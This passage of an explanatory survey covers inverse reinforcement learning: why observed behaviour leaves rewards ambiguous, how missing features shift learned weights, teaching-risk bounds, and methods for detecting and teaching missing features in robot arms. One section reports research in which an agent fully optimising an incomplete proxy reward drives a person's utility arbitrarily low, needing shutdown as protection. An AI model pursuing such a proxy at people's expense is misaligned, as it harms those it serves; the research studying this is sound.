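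*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced an earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC also gives an upper bound on regret, but it does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Such a distance therefore assigns the two reward functions on the grid the same number whether the floor is slippery or dry. A positive number overstates their difference on the slippery floor, where acting on either loses nothing, and zero understates it on the dry floor, where they are completely reversed.

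STARC takes the transition probabilities and the discount factor into account, so a distance of 0 applies only to the environment used to calculate it. The calculation also requires both reward functions, so researchers can run it in simulations, where they wrote the true reward themselves, but not on data from a real person, whose true reward they don't know.

### Watching the same person in several environments

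The learner might be able to distinguish two candidates by observing the person in two environments. In the kitchen, let x be the reward for delivering the coffee and y the reward for a spill, with leaving the cup where it is worth 0. Observing her with a dry cup gives the learner one equation, 0.9x + 0.1y = 3. If a wet cup slips half the time, carrying it is worth 0.5 · 5 − 0.5 · 15 = −5 to her, which gives a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = −5. Only x = 5 and y = −15 satisfy both. The candidate that rewarded spills predicts she would be even keener to carry a wet cup, and her behaviour rules it out.

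*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studied this remedy for people who maximise causal entropy and whose rewards depend on the state and action. Skalse and Abate report that the paper showed that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. The environments have to differ in a relevant way. A second kitchen where cups also slip 10% of the time would only give the same equation as the first.

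Real people can supply some of this variety. The same person drives on dry and icy roads, and an experimenter can hand someone a wet cup. The learner may need many observations in the new setting, since a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would carry the wet cup only about once in 150 opportunities. The learner must also know how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she believes that a wet cup slips 30% of the time and the learner assumes she knows the true figure of 50%, it will infer a reward of −6 for a spill instead of −15. The method also assumes that her reward is the same in both settings, and it doesn't test this assumption when it has only as many equations as unknowns.

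Different discount factors would help for the same reason. In the two rooms, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 would walk from A to B under the shaped reward, but would usually stay under her true reward. If she is Boltzmann-rational and β is known, observing her behaviour with discount factors of both 0.9 and 0.5 would determine her reward up to an added constant. However, nobody can set a person's discount factor the way a programmer can set an artificial agent's. Skalse and Abate note that even estimating how people discount future rewards is difficult, and that published estimates vary fairly widely. An experimenter could instead vary the delay before each reward, since a longer delay discounts it more heavily. The learner would still need to know how much each additional day of delay reduces a reward's value to her, and people may not discount at a constant rate.

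### Choosing the simplest reward

When no other environment is available, the learner can add assumptions about what rewards people are likely to have, commonly that the reward depends only on the state. Any leftover potential must then have the same expected value in the next state whichever action the person takes, or the shaped reward would depend on the action. If she can always either stay or move reliably to a neighbouring state, and every state is connected to the rest, the potential must be the same everywhere, and only a constant remains undetermined. Adversarial IRL, which Shehab and colleagues mention, often selects state-only rewards because they transfer well. Skalse and Abate point out that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. The person in the two rooms disliked walking, and a reward that depends only on which room she is in cannot express that.

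Another assumption is sparsity, which favours reward functions with few non-zero entries. In the two-room example, the true reward has two non-zero entries, one for each walk. The shaped version has three, and with larger potentials in both rooms it would have four. Six candidates tie for the fewest, with two each, including one that rewards staying in either room and gives nothing for walking, so sparsity doesn't identify her reward. It does remove the candidates with large potentials, and under each of the six that remain, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would correctly stay where it is.

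Shehab and colleagues apply assumptions of this kind to a harder version of the problem, in which the reward may change at every time step before a fixed deadline. They start from a formula for the complete set of candidates under the maximum entropy model:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)] + νₜ(s).

Here πₜ is the person's policy at time t, and ν is any function that assigns a value to each state at each time and equals zero at the deadline. Every choice of ν gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy, so the reward function has one free number for each state and time step.

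Their first assumption is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline and finds the longest final stretch of time in which a single reward can explain the behaviour. It then does the same for the time before that stretch, and repeats until it reaches the start. Minimising the number of changes is hard for problems of this type in general, but they prove that this procedure finds the minimum in polynomial time, so the running time grows manageably with the size of the problem.

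If the reward doesn't change over time, observing how the person's choices shift as the deadline approaches gives some of the information that observing her in a second environment would. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts. Suppose she then stays in A as often as she goes to B, which means the two actions have the same immediate reward. With two steps left, she also considers where she will be for the last one. If she now goes to B 73% of the time, and doesn't discount future rewards, then being in B with one step left is worth 1 more to her than being in A.

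Their second assumption is that a few features, unknown to the learner in advance, explain the reward at every time step. In a table of rewards with one column per time step, the number of features needed is the table's rank, which is the smallest number of columns that can be combined to produce all the others. Minimising rank exactly is difficult, so they minimise a related quantity that standard optimisation methods can handle. They report that, in several grid worlds, their methods recovered rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

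Both methods need the transition probabilities, a known deadline and the person's action probabilities at each time step. They can use estimates from a finite number of demonstrations, but a real person would have to face the same situations many times with the same amount of time left. This is feasible in a repeated laboratory task but much less so in ordinary life. Selecting the simpler reward function also assumes that the person's preferences are simple. Someone who likes B a little and dislikes A a little may behave exactly like someone who only likes B, and a method that selects the simpler explanation will infer that both people only like B.

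## How missing features distort the learned reward

In the previous section, the person's true reward was always among the rewards the learner considered, even when the data couldn't single it out. This is usually not the case when the learner lacks a feature the person cares about. The learner then fits the person's behaviour as well as it can with the features it has, which can greatly change the weights on those features.

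### How designers choose features

Designers usually write the feature list by hand, starting with what they think people care about. For example, *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses speed to represent the wish to drive fast and the influence of traffic rules, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) to represent comfort, and two distances to other cars to represent how drivers affect one another.

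The machine's sensing limits which features can be used. *Driving with Style* (2019) uses 12 features for automated driving, and the car's perception system supplies maps of their values in the surroundings. Seven describe the car's motion. Others include the distance to the lane centre and to the curbs, the car's angle to the driving direction at the end of a manoeuvre, and conflict areas such as zebra crossings. If the car can't detect ice, there can be no feature for it, even if the driver adjusts to it a great deal.

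In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, Gonon and Billard (2023) use only four features to describe people walking through a crowd: the effort of accelerating, deviation from the person's desired velocity, closeness to others and the threat of a collision. They say they chose these four for simplicity and consider them the most essential.

Researchers rarely claim that their lists of features are complete. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) says a set of hand-coded driving features is good enough to produce a reasonable path but probably can't fully describe a driver's reward or distinguish between driving styles. Arora and Doshi call it challenging and often unrealistic to specify the complete set of features. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*,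 call feature selection a crucial design choice.

### What a list of features rules out

Suppose an environment has 100 states and the person's reward depends only on the state. Her reward function then consists of 100 numbers. A learner with eight features can set only eight weights, which determine all 100 numbers. It must give the same reward to any two states with the same feature values. For example, the robot without a height feature must score a low pose and a high pose equally whenever its other features match.

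The rewards that the learner can express form an eight-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. If the true reward pointed in a random direction, this subspace would capture on average only 8% of its squared length. A sensible designer's features will capture much more, because people's rewards aren't random and the designer knows something about them.

The formula for each feature also limits which rewards the learner can represent. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018), a study of lane changes, measures closeness to each surrounding car as e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance. This number falls by 63% with every extra unit of distance. If a driver is equally uncomfortable with any car inside a certain distance and ignores all cars beyond it, no weight on this feature will describe her, even though closeness is one of the features.

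### Weights shift onto correlated features

When a feature is missing, the learner's weights on other features can absorb part of its effect. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a low and a high path for moving a cup of coffee. The paths differ in height by one unit, and she gives height a weight of −2, so she takes the low path 88.1% of the time. She doesn't care about the laptop on the table, but the learner measures only the distance from the laptop. One path always passes one unit farther from it than the other.

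If the low path is always the one farther from the laptop, the learner infers a weight of +2 on distance from the laptop and predicts her choices perfectly. If the low path is farther in only 80% of her choices, she takes the farther path 72.8% of the time, and the learned weight tends to +0.99. The weight tends to zero at 50% and to −0.99 at 20%, where the negative weight implies that she likes to have coffee near the laptop.

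When the weights are small, a simple formula approximates the result:

learned weight ≈ w₁ + b · w₂.

Here w₁ is the true weight of the measured feature and w₂ is the true weight of the missing one. The slope b is the average change in the missing feature with each one-unit increase in the measured feature, across the choices the person faces. Statisticians call the extra term b · w₂ omitted-variable bias. In the 80% case, b is −0.6 and the formula gives +1.2, somewhat above the exact +0.99. With a weight of −0.2 on height instead of −2, the formula and the exact calculation both give 0.12. The earlier route-choice example, in which the learner had no feature for traffic, follows the same pattern.

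If the learner has several features, the effect of the missing one spreads over all of them. Each receives a share that depends on how well it predicts the missing feature when the others stay the same.

The slope b depends on where the learner observed the person. The shifted weight improves the learner's predictions as long as b stays the same, but can make them worse if someone moves the laptop and b changes.

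### Refitting the same behaviour with different features

Researchers can look for such shifts by fitting a reward to the same recorded behaviour twice, with different features. Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California, 100 for training and 53 for testing. One fit used features for speed, comfort, progress towards the target lane and safety. The other added courtesy, which they defined as the extra cost that a driver's manoeuvre imposes on another driver. They learned costs rather than rewards, so a higher weight means drivers avoid something more strongly. The weight on distance from the target lane was 1 in both fits.

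| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Squared deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to surrounding cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | none | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean drivers care more about that feature. But if the weights measured the drivers' priorities, the ratio between any two weights should be similar in both fits. The weight on speed is about 36 times the weight on jerk in the fit without courtesy, but only about 1/340 of it in the fit with courtesy, so the ratio changes by a factor of roughly 12,000.

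Sun and colleagues don't explain the change. Correlation between the features is a plausible cause, since a driver who avoids making others brake will also choose her speed and acceleration differently. But they report no margins of error for the weights, so some of the change may be due to 100 lane changes being too few to determine the weights well. The new weights may also not be the true ones, since the longer list of features may still lack something. On the test set, the paths planned with the courtesy feature were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind.

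Replacing one feature with a similar one can also change the learned weights a lot. Gonon and Billard learned cost functions from people walking through a shopping mall, using 22 samples of 4.8 seconds, each with several people. They fitted the data once with squared acceleration and once with a smooth version of its magnitude, keeping the other three features the same. With the weight on acceleration set to 1, the weight on deviation from the desired velocity was 0.04 in the first fit and 7.5 in the second. Much of this increase arises only because a weight of 1 on acceleration means something different in each fit. The ratio between the weights on velocity and on collision threat doesn't depend on that scaling, and it rose from 2.8 to 11.4.

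Both of these cost functions produced believable walking. The researchers tested them on 99 samples from a university campus, none of which they had used for training. Planning with the first led to four collisions and planning with the second led to none, compared with two in the recorded data and 38 if everyone had kept a constant velocity. The collision counts alone give little reason to suspect that the two functions differ by a factor of four in how heavily they weight pedestrians' desired velocity against the risk of a collision.

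In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig compared predictions instead of weights. They fitted rewards to lane changes from two American highways and a set of German ones, first with five common features and then with two more that measured how unpredictable nearby cars were. They judged a car unpredictable when an existing model had just made large errors in predicting its position. The two extra features brought the planned paths closer to the human ones on all seven test sets, by 1% to 14%, with a weighted average of 5.86%. On the set with the largest improvement, the average error fell from 6.12 to 5.27 metres, although errors varied between lane changes by more than four metres.

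The longer list also made the planned driving more cautious near erratic cars, usually in the way human drivers were. In one case, the planned car kept its distance for too long because the car in front was accelerating unexpectedly, even though the acceleration was widening the gap. Samavi and colleagues warn that any extra feature might improve the fit if it differs enough from the existing ones. Their results therefore suggest that the five-feature list was incomplete, but don't establish that the missing feature was unpredictability.

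### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) work out how much a learner can lose because of features it can't see, when rewards are weighted sums of features. A teacher demonstrates a task whose true reward is R(s) = w\* · φ(s), where the vector of true weights w\* has length 1. Instead of φ(s), the learner sees A·φ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A selects some of the features and drops the rest. It can also blend features, like a sensor that reports only the sum of tilt and height.

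Some changes in the features are invisible to the learner. These are the vectors v for which Av = 0, such as a change in height when A drops height. The teaching risk is

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

The risk equals the length of the part of w\* that lies in invisible directions. It ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that matters for the reward, to 1, when it sees nothing that matters. If A only drops some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. With weights of 0.8 on tilt and −0.6 on height, for example, a learner without height has a risk of 0.6 and a learner without tilt has a risk of 0.8. The risk depends on the units, because measuring height in centimetres instead of metres changes its weight. Calculating the risk also requires the true weights, so a designer can't work it out from demonstrations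 alone.

Let μ(T) and μ(L) be the feature expectations of the teacher's and the learner's policies. Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that the learner has matched the teacher closely in the features it sees, so that A·μ(T) and A·μ(L) are less than ε apart. The difference between their true returns then satisfies

|w\* · μ(T) − w\* · μ(L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π).

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

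- ε limits the mismatch that the learner can see. It can shrink with more demonstrations and better optimisation.
- σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction that is perpendicular to all the invisible ones. If a sensor reports a feature at a tenth of its real size, σ(A) can be no more than 0.1, and a small visible mismatch may then correspond to a real one ten times as large.
- ρ(A; w\*) is the teaching risk.
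- diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. It measures how differently an agent could behave in this environment.

The proof divides the difference between the two policies into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has a length below ε/σ(A), so it can't change the return by more than that. The invisible part may be as long as the diameter, but it can reduce the reward only through the component of w\* in invisible directions, which has length ρ. When the learner sees every feature at its real size, σ(A) is 1, ρ is 0 and the bound reduces to ε, which is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation. If ρ is above 0, the second term remains however many demonstrations the learner receives.

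Haug and colleagues tested the bound on a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 square blocks, each with its own feature. They gave learners random worldviews, trained them to match an optimal policy and compared their true returns. The returns varied less when the teaching risk was lower, which is consistent with the theorem. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound was usually too pessimistic. High risk mattered less when the discount factor was closer to 1, because a learner that knows of only one distant source of reward then has time to reach it.

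### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row. An agent starts in a random cell and must move to an adjacent cell at each step. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The feature weights, which are also the cells' rewards, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, all divided by √2.5 to give the weight vector a length of 1. The best policy is to move right to the fifth cell and then alternate between the fourth and fifth cells.

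Suppose the learner sees only the feature for the middle cell, whose weight is zero. All of w\* then lies in invisible directions, and the teaching risk is 1. The learner can tell when and how often the agent visits the middle cell, but it can't tell left from right. The mirror image of the best policy, which goes left and alternates between the first and second cells, has the same expected visits to the middle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.54 for both. A learner that matches this number perfectly might adopt either policy, but the best policy has a true return of +6.2 and its mirror image −6.2, in the original units.

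A mediocre demonstration can be safer for the learner. Suppose the teacher goes to the middle cell as quickly as possible and then alternates between the third and fourth cells, for a return of only 2.1. Only one other deterministic policy matches these visits to the middle cell. It alternates between the second and third cells, for a return of −2.1. The learner's worst case therefore improves from −6.2 to −2.1, even though the teacher performs worse.

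The two demonstrations differ in how much of the behaviour the learner can see. The best policy crosses the middle cell at most once, and the learner knows only that the agent doesn't come back afterwards. The mediocre policy returns to the middle at every second step, so a learner matching it must stay within one cell of the middle. The teacher gives up some reward to keep the behaviour where the learner can see it. This improves only the learner's worst-case return. If the learner were equally likely to choose either matching policy, its average return would be zero after either demonstration.

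Adding the feature for the rightmost cell leaves invisible weights of −1, −0.5 and 0.5, so the risk falls to √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.77. The best policy's discounted visits to the rightmost cell total 4.3 and those of its mirror image total 0.2, so the learner can easily tell the two policies apart. No other policy visits the rightmost cell as much as the best one does, so a learner that matches this total exactly must behave perfectly.

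In this example, the bound in Theorem 1 is nearly tight in one case and loose in another. With the weights scaled to length 1, the diameter is about 8.3. When the learner sees only the middle cell and matches it exactly, the bound is 8.3, and the real gap between the best policy and its mirror image is 7.8. When the learner also sees the rightmost cell, the bound is still 6.4, but the real gap is zero for a learner that matches the best policy. The bound covers every change in the features that the learner cannot see, including many that no policy could produce.

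### When the best behaviour looks suboptimal

A missing feature can also make perfect demonstrations look flawed. Proposition 1 in the same paper applies whenever the teaching risk is above zero. Under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for the person's true reward is suboptimal for every reward the learner can express, except a reward of zero everywhere. A learner that assumes the demonstrations are optimal would then find no nonzero reward that explains them, even if the person made no mistakes.

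The proposition assumes that the feature expectations of all policies form a solid shape with a smooth boundary, like a ball. The optimal policy's feature expectations are the point of this shape farthest in the direction of w\*. On a smooth surface, each point is the farthest in exactly one direction. If w\* has an invisible part, none of the learner's rewards point in exactly the same direction as w\*, so each is maximized at a different point from w\*.

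Finite environments with more than one feature do not meet this assumption. They have a finite number of deterministic policies, and the feature expectations of every other policy are weighted averages of theirs. The set of feature expectations therefore has corners and flat faces. A corner can be the farthest point in a range of directions, so a reward that is somewhat wrong may still have the right optimal policy. Haug and colleagues define their environments with a finite number of states, so the proposition doesn't apply directly even to their own examples.

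The row of cells shows both possibilities. If only the middle cell is visible, the proposition's conclusion happens to be true. The best policy crosses that cell once and doesn't return, but a positive weight on it favours returning as often as possible, and a negative weight favours never entering it from the left. If the rightmost cell is also visible, the risk is still 0.77, but a reward of 1 for that cell and 0 elsewhere makes the best policy optimal.

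A weaker result doesn't need the smooth boundary. If the risk ρ is below 1, the learner can express some reward, with weights of length 1, under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. A learner with a small teaching risk can therefore find a reward that makes excellent demonstrations look nearly optimal. With a risk of 0.77 in the row of cells, the formula allows a shortfall of about 10, although the real one is zero.

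### Optimising an incomplete reward

The harm from a wrong weight also depends on how hard an agent pursues the learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small misplaced reward causes severe misalignment. An agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards a terminal goal, or go on to the terminal goal. The faulty reward gives a large amount M for the terminal goal and a small amount for the instrumental one. Pursuing the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward. The agent gets a higher average, M/20, by staying at the instrumental goal, so it never moves on. Weight shifting could produce this kind of reward, since a learner with a feature for the means but none for the end will tend to reward the means.

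*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent fully optimises a reward that omits some of what a person cares about. In the paper's model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing others. The agent receives a proxy reward that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It raises this reward step by step until it reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

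Suppose a passenger cares equally about speed x and comfort y, so her utility is x + y. Speed and comfort must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The car's reward includes only speed. The car starts with a slow, comfortable ride and gives up as little comfort as it can for each gain in speed.

| Speed (the car's reward) | Comfort | Passenger's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
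| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | −7.44 |

At first the passenger benefits, because the early gains in speed reduce comfort only slightly. Her utility is highest when speed and comfort are equal. After that, she loses more and more comfort for smaller and smaller gains in speed. Speed can never exceed the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), but comfort has no lower limit unless something else provides one.

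Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Their condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of physically possible states that give the person at least that much utility is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within the set. In other words, if anything changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the person below that level, whichever method the agent uses, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it some proxy can be optimised along a path that keeps returning the person to an acceptable level of utility.

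Omitting an attribute does limited harm if that attribute can't fall far. If comfort in the example can't drop below −2, the passenger's utility never falls below about −1.4. The harm is also limited if attributes trade off at a constant rate. If the limit were x + y ≤ 0 instead, a car that wasted nothing could exchange comfort for speed indefinitely and her utility would stay at 0.

An agent that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged also avoids the problem. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the included attributes as the person does in that situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping the omitted attributes unchanged is hard, because there are probably many of them and nobody has listed them.

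Their other remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly. This works only if the agent is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only to gain more of an included one. An agent free to waste resources could do great damage for a tiny improvement in the proxy, and the only guaranteed protection would be to switch it off immediately. For an efficient agent, the proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility the person gains per unit of resources an attribute uses. Small improvements in this proxy then also increase her utility. Sensitivities change as the attributes change, so she has to revise the list before the agent has changed the attributes too much.

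These improvements can stop before reaching the best outcome. In the model, the person can reach that outcome by combining the two remedies. At each step, she asks the agent to trade only between the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and to keep all the others constant. To do this, she must know how much she values every attribute, and the agent must be able to keep even the attributes missing from its reward constant.

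The theorem covers only proxies that value each included attribute in the right direction. An IRL learner can give a feature the wrong sign, as in the laptop example, and then even mild optimisation can make things worse. But an agent that only reproduces a person's average feature totals doesn't push any of them to an extreme, so it avoids the kind of overoptimisation in the theorem. It can still lose reward through the features it doesn't see, and teaching risk helps to bound that loss.

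## Detecting a missing feature and adding it

A robot can look for signs of a missing feature by checking whether any reward it can express explains a person's demonstrations well. If she moves a cup along a path that scores badly under all of those rewards, she may be careless, or something the robot doesn't measure may matter to her.

### Inferring confidence along with the weights

Andreea Bobu and four co-authors turned this idea into a detector in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot uses a version of Boltzmann rationality for whole paths,

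P(ζ | w, β) = exp(β w · f(ζ)) / Z(w, β),

which adds β to the path formula of Ziebart and colleagues. Designers usually set β in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights. At β = 0 her choices are random, whatever the weights.

To keep β separate from the scale of the weights, the researchers allow only weight vectors of length 1. The weights then describe how much the features matter relative to one another, and β describes how well those weights explain her behaviour.

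The update works as follows:

1. List the candidate combinations of w and β and give each the same probability. For an arm with three features (efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop), the researchers used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability of the path the person demonstrated. Z would require a sum over every possible path, so the researchers approximate it with 1,500 sampled ones.
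3. Multiply each combination's probability by the result and rescale so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat for every further demonstration.
5. Look at β. If its most probable value is below a chosen threshold for every w, the robot concludes that its features can't explain the person. It can then stop and ask her, or disregard what she did.

A small example shows the effect of inferring β. Suppose the robot considers only two possible preferences, that the person wants the cup near the table or that she wants it away from the laptop, and only two values of β, 0 and 2. There are four paths, with the following rewards.

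| Path | Reward if she cares about the table | Reward if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | −2 |
| Around the laptop | −2 | 0 |
| Shortest route | −2 | −2 |
| Away from her body | −2 | −1 |

If she takes the low path, the probability that she cares about the table rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that β is 2 rises from 50% to 66%. Now suppose that she takes the last path because she wants to keep the coffee away from her body, a distance the robot doesn't measure. A robot with β fixed at 2 assigns an 87% probability to her caring about the laptop, because this path passes a little farther from it. A robot that infers β assigns only 58% to her caring about the laptop, and it assigns 79% to β = 0. It favors β = 0 because a person choosing at random would take this path 25% of the time, while a person who cares about the laptop and has β = 2 would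 take it only 12% of the time.

The difference grows with more demonstrations. After three like the last one, the robot with a fixed β is 99.7% sure about the laptop. The other robot is 52% sure about the laptop and 95% sure that neither explanation accounts for her choices. It has avoided a false conclusion, though it still hasn't identified what she wants.

### Twelve people and a seven-joint arm

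The researchers asked 12 people to guide a real seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, over a laptop, to just above a table. They told the participants what to prioritise and afterwards ran the inference with the same three features every time.

Distance from the laptop was one of those features. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two passed too close to the laptop. The robot still found the correct weights from all 12 combined, but the most probable β fell to about 1, from about 100 for a good single demonstration.

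The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, something the robot had no feature for. As intended, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weight vectors and favoured the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations made its low confidence even clearer.

But the result changed when people started from a different position with the same instruction. Some of their paths kept well away from the laptop as well as the body. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop explanation. The researchers consider the robot's conclusions reasonable even here, since it could do its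 original task using the other feature, but this works only while the laptop stays in the same place.

A feature can also seem to be missing when it is already on the robot's list. The robot measured closeness to the table as a sum over the whole path, so in the best demonstration a person would lower the cup immediately and then move it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which they found more natural. A single demonstration of this kind didn't clearly identify the right weights, but all 12 demonstrations together did.

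### Learning less from unexplained corrections

People may also push a robot while it works instead of demonstrating the whole task. The robot then has to respond almost at once, too quickly to update a large table of weights and confidence values. The same researchers therefore estimate β from how efficiently the person pushes:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)].

Here u is her push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much she dislikes effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and she pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1. The sideways force doesn't change the height, so the difference in brackets is 10 − 9 = 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16 and β is a sixteenth as large. That much extra effort suggests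 that she was trying to change something other than height.

The robot converts β into a probability p that its features explain the correction, then updates the weights:

new w = w + α · p · [f(corrected path) − f(planned path)],

where α is the size of the step. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 and learn the full amount from every push. If p is close to 0, the weights hardly change.

To relate β to p, the researchers first collected corrections from 12 more people, whose intentions they had assigned. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (p-value = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learns from every push will pick up preferences that nobody expressed.

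They then ran a study in which 12 participants corrected the arm as it learned, using both methods without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the problem in only one task of each pair. Each participant first watched the path they were supposed to teach, which gave the researchers a known goal for comparison. The researchers measured regret as the difference between the feature totals of that path and those of the robot's actual path.

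Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001). Regret didn't differ significantly between the methods when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991), so there was no sign that the extra caution slowed useful learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether it completed the task or understood what they wanted didn't differ significantly. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle.

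### When a missing feature escapes detection

A measured feature that correlates with a missing one can hide its absence, and the better the resulting wrong weight fits the person's choices, the harder it is to detect. In the cup example from the previous section, the person cares about height but the robot measures only distance from the laptop. With a weight of length 1, the robot infers β = 2 if the low path is always the one farther from the laptop, β = 0.99 if it is farther in 80% of her choices, and β = 0 if it is farther in half of them. In the first case the robot is as confident as it would be if it measured height, and it loses confidence only as the correlation weakens.

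Moving the laptop between demonstrations would expose the error, because the cup would stay low wherever the laptop stood. A designer who doesn't know which feature is missing has to vary many things at once. The researchers also call for large, diverse sets of human input, so that no single wrong explanation fits all of it.

Low confidence is also ambiguous. In the earlier route example, a person who avoided busy roads took the faster route exactly half the time, and so would someone who chose by tossing a coin. A robot that doesn't record traffic would infer β = 0 for both. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. A person who decides by some rule other than the Boltzmann formula may look inconsistent even if the robot measures everything she cares about.

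Giving the robot a richer set of possible rewards makes detection even harder. If the set is rich enough, almost any single demonstration will fit some reward in it, and the robot will have no evidence that a feature is missing. The researchers regard this as a fundamental difficulty.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected that it lacks a feature, it can ask the person to teach the feature directly instead of ignoring her. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. They reason that someone who has just corrected a robot probably knows which aspect of the task she was correcting.

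The researchers ask her for feature traces rather than numerical values of the feature in many different states, because assigning numbers would take a lot of effort and people do it unreliably. A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, she places the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

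A neural network then learns a function φ that gives a number to each state. For two states s and s′ on the same trace, with s coming first, the training process raises

P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Every pair of states on a trace provides one such comparison, so a trace of 31 states gives 465 comparisons and ten such traces give 4,650. These comparisons only rank states within a trace. To put the traces on a common scale, training also pushes every starting state towards the same high value and every final state towards the same low value. For features that don't fit this pattern, the person can enter percentages to show that a trace began or ended partway along the scale.

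The robot adds φ to its list with a weight of 0. It then uses the push that it couldn't explain before to update the new weight.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the extended journal version, suggests why traces may teach a feature better than demonstrations. A good demonstration avoids the space above the laptop, while a trace starts there and shows the robot what to avoid. A demonstration also reflects all the person's priorities at once, so the robot must work out both what matters and how much it matters from the same path.

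### The comparison with deep IRL

Deep IRL uses a neural network to learn the reward from the raw state, such as the positions of joints and objects, without a list of features. Bobu and colleagues compared it with feature traces on the real arm in three tasks. In each task, the true reward gave equal weight to one known and one unknown feature and no weight to a third, the cup's orientation. The unknown feature was distance from the laptop, height above the table, or distance from a person, with more room needed in front of the person than at their sides.

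A person who knew how the method worked provided all the data. Each method received up to ten inputs, but demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31, so deep IRL had more raw data. It also had access to the known features.

The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true one on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Feature traces gave a smaller average error than deep IRL whatever the amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Their error fell as the number of traces rose, while deep IRL did not improve consistently with up to ten demonstrations. Paths planned with the trace-based rewards also earned more true reward (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics don't measure how large they are or how much results would vary from one teacher to another.

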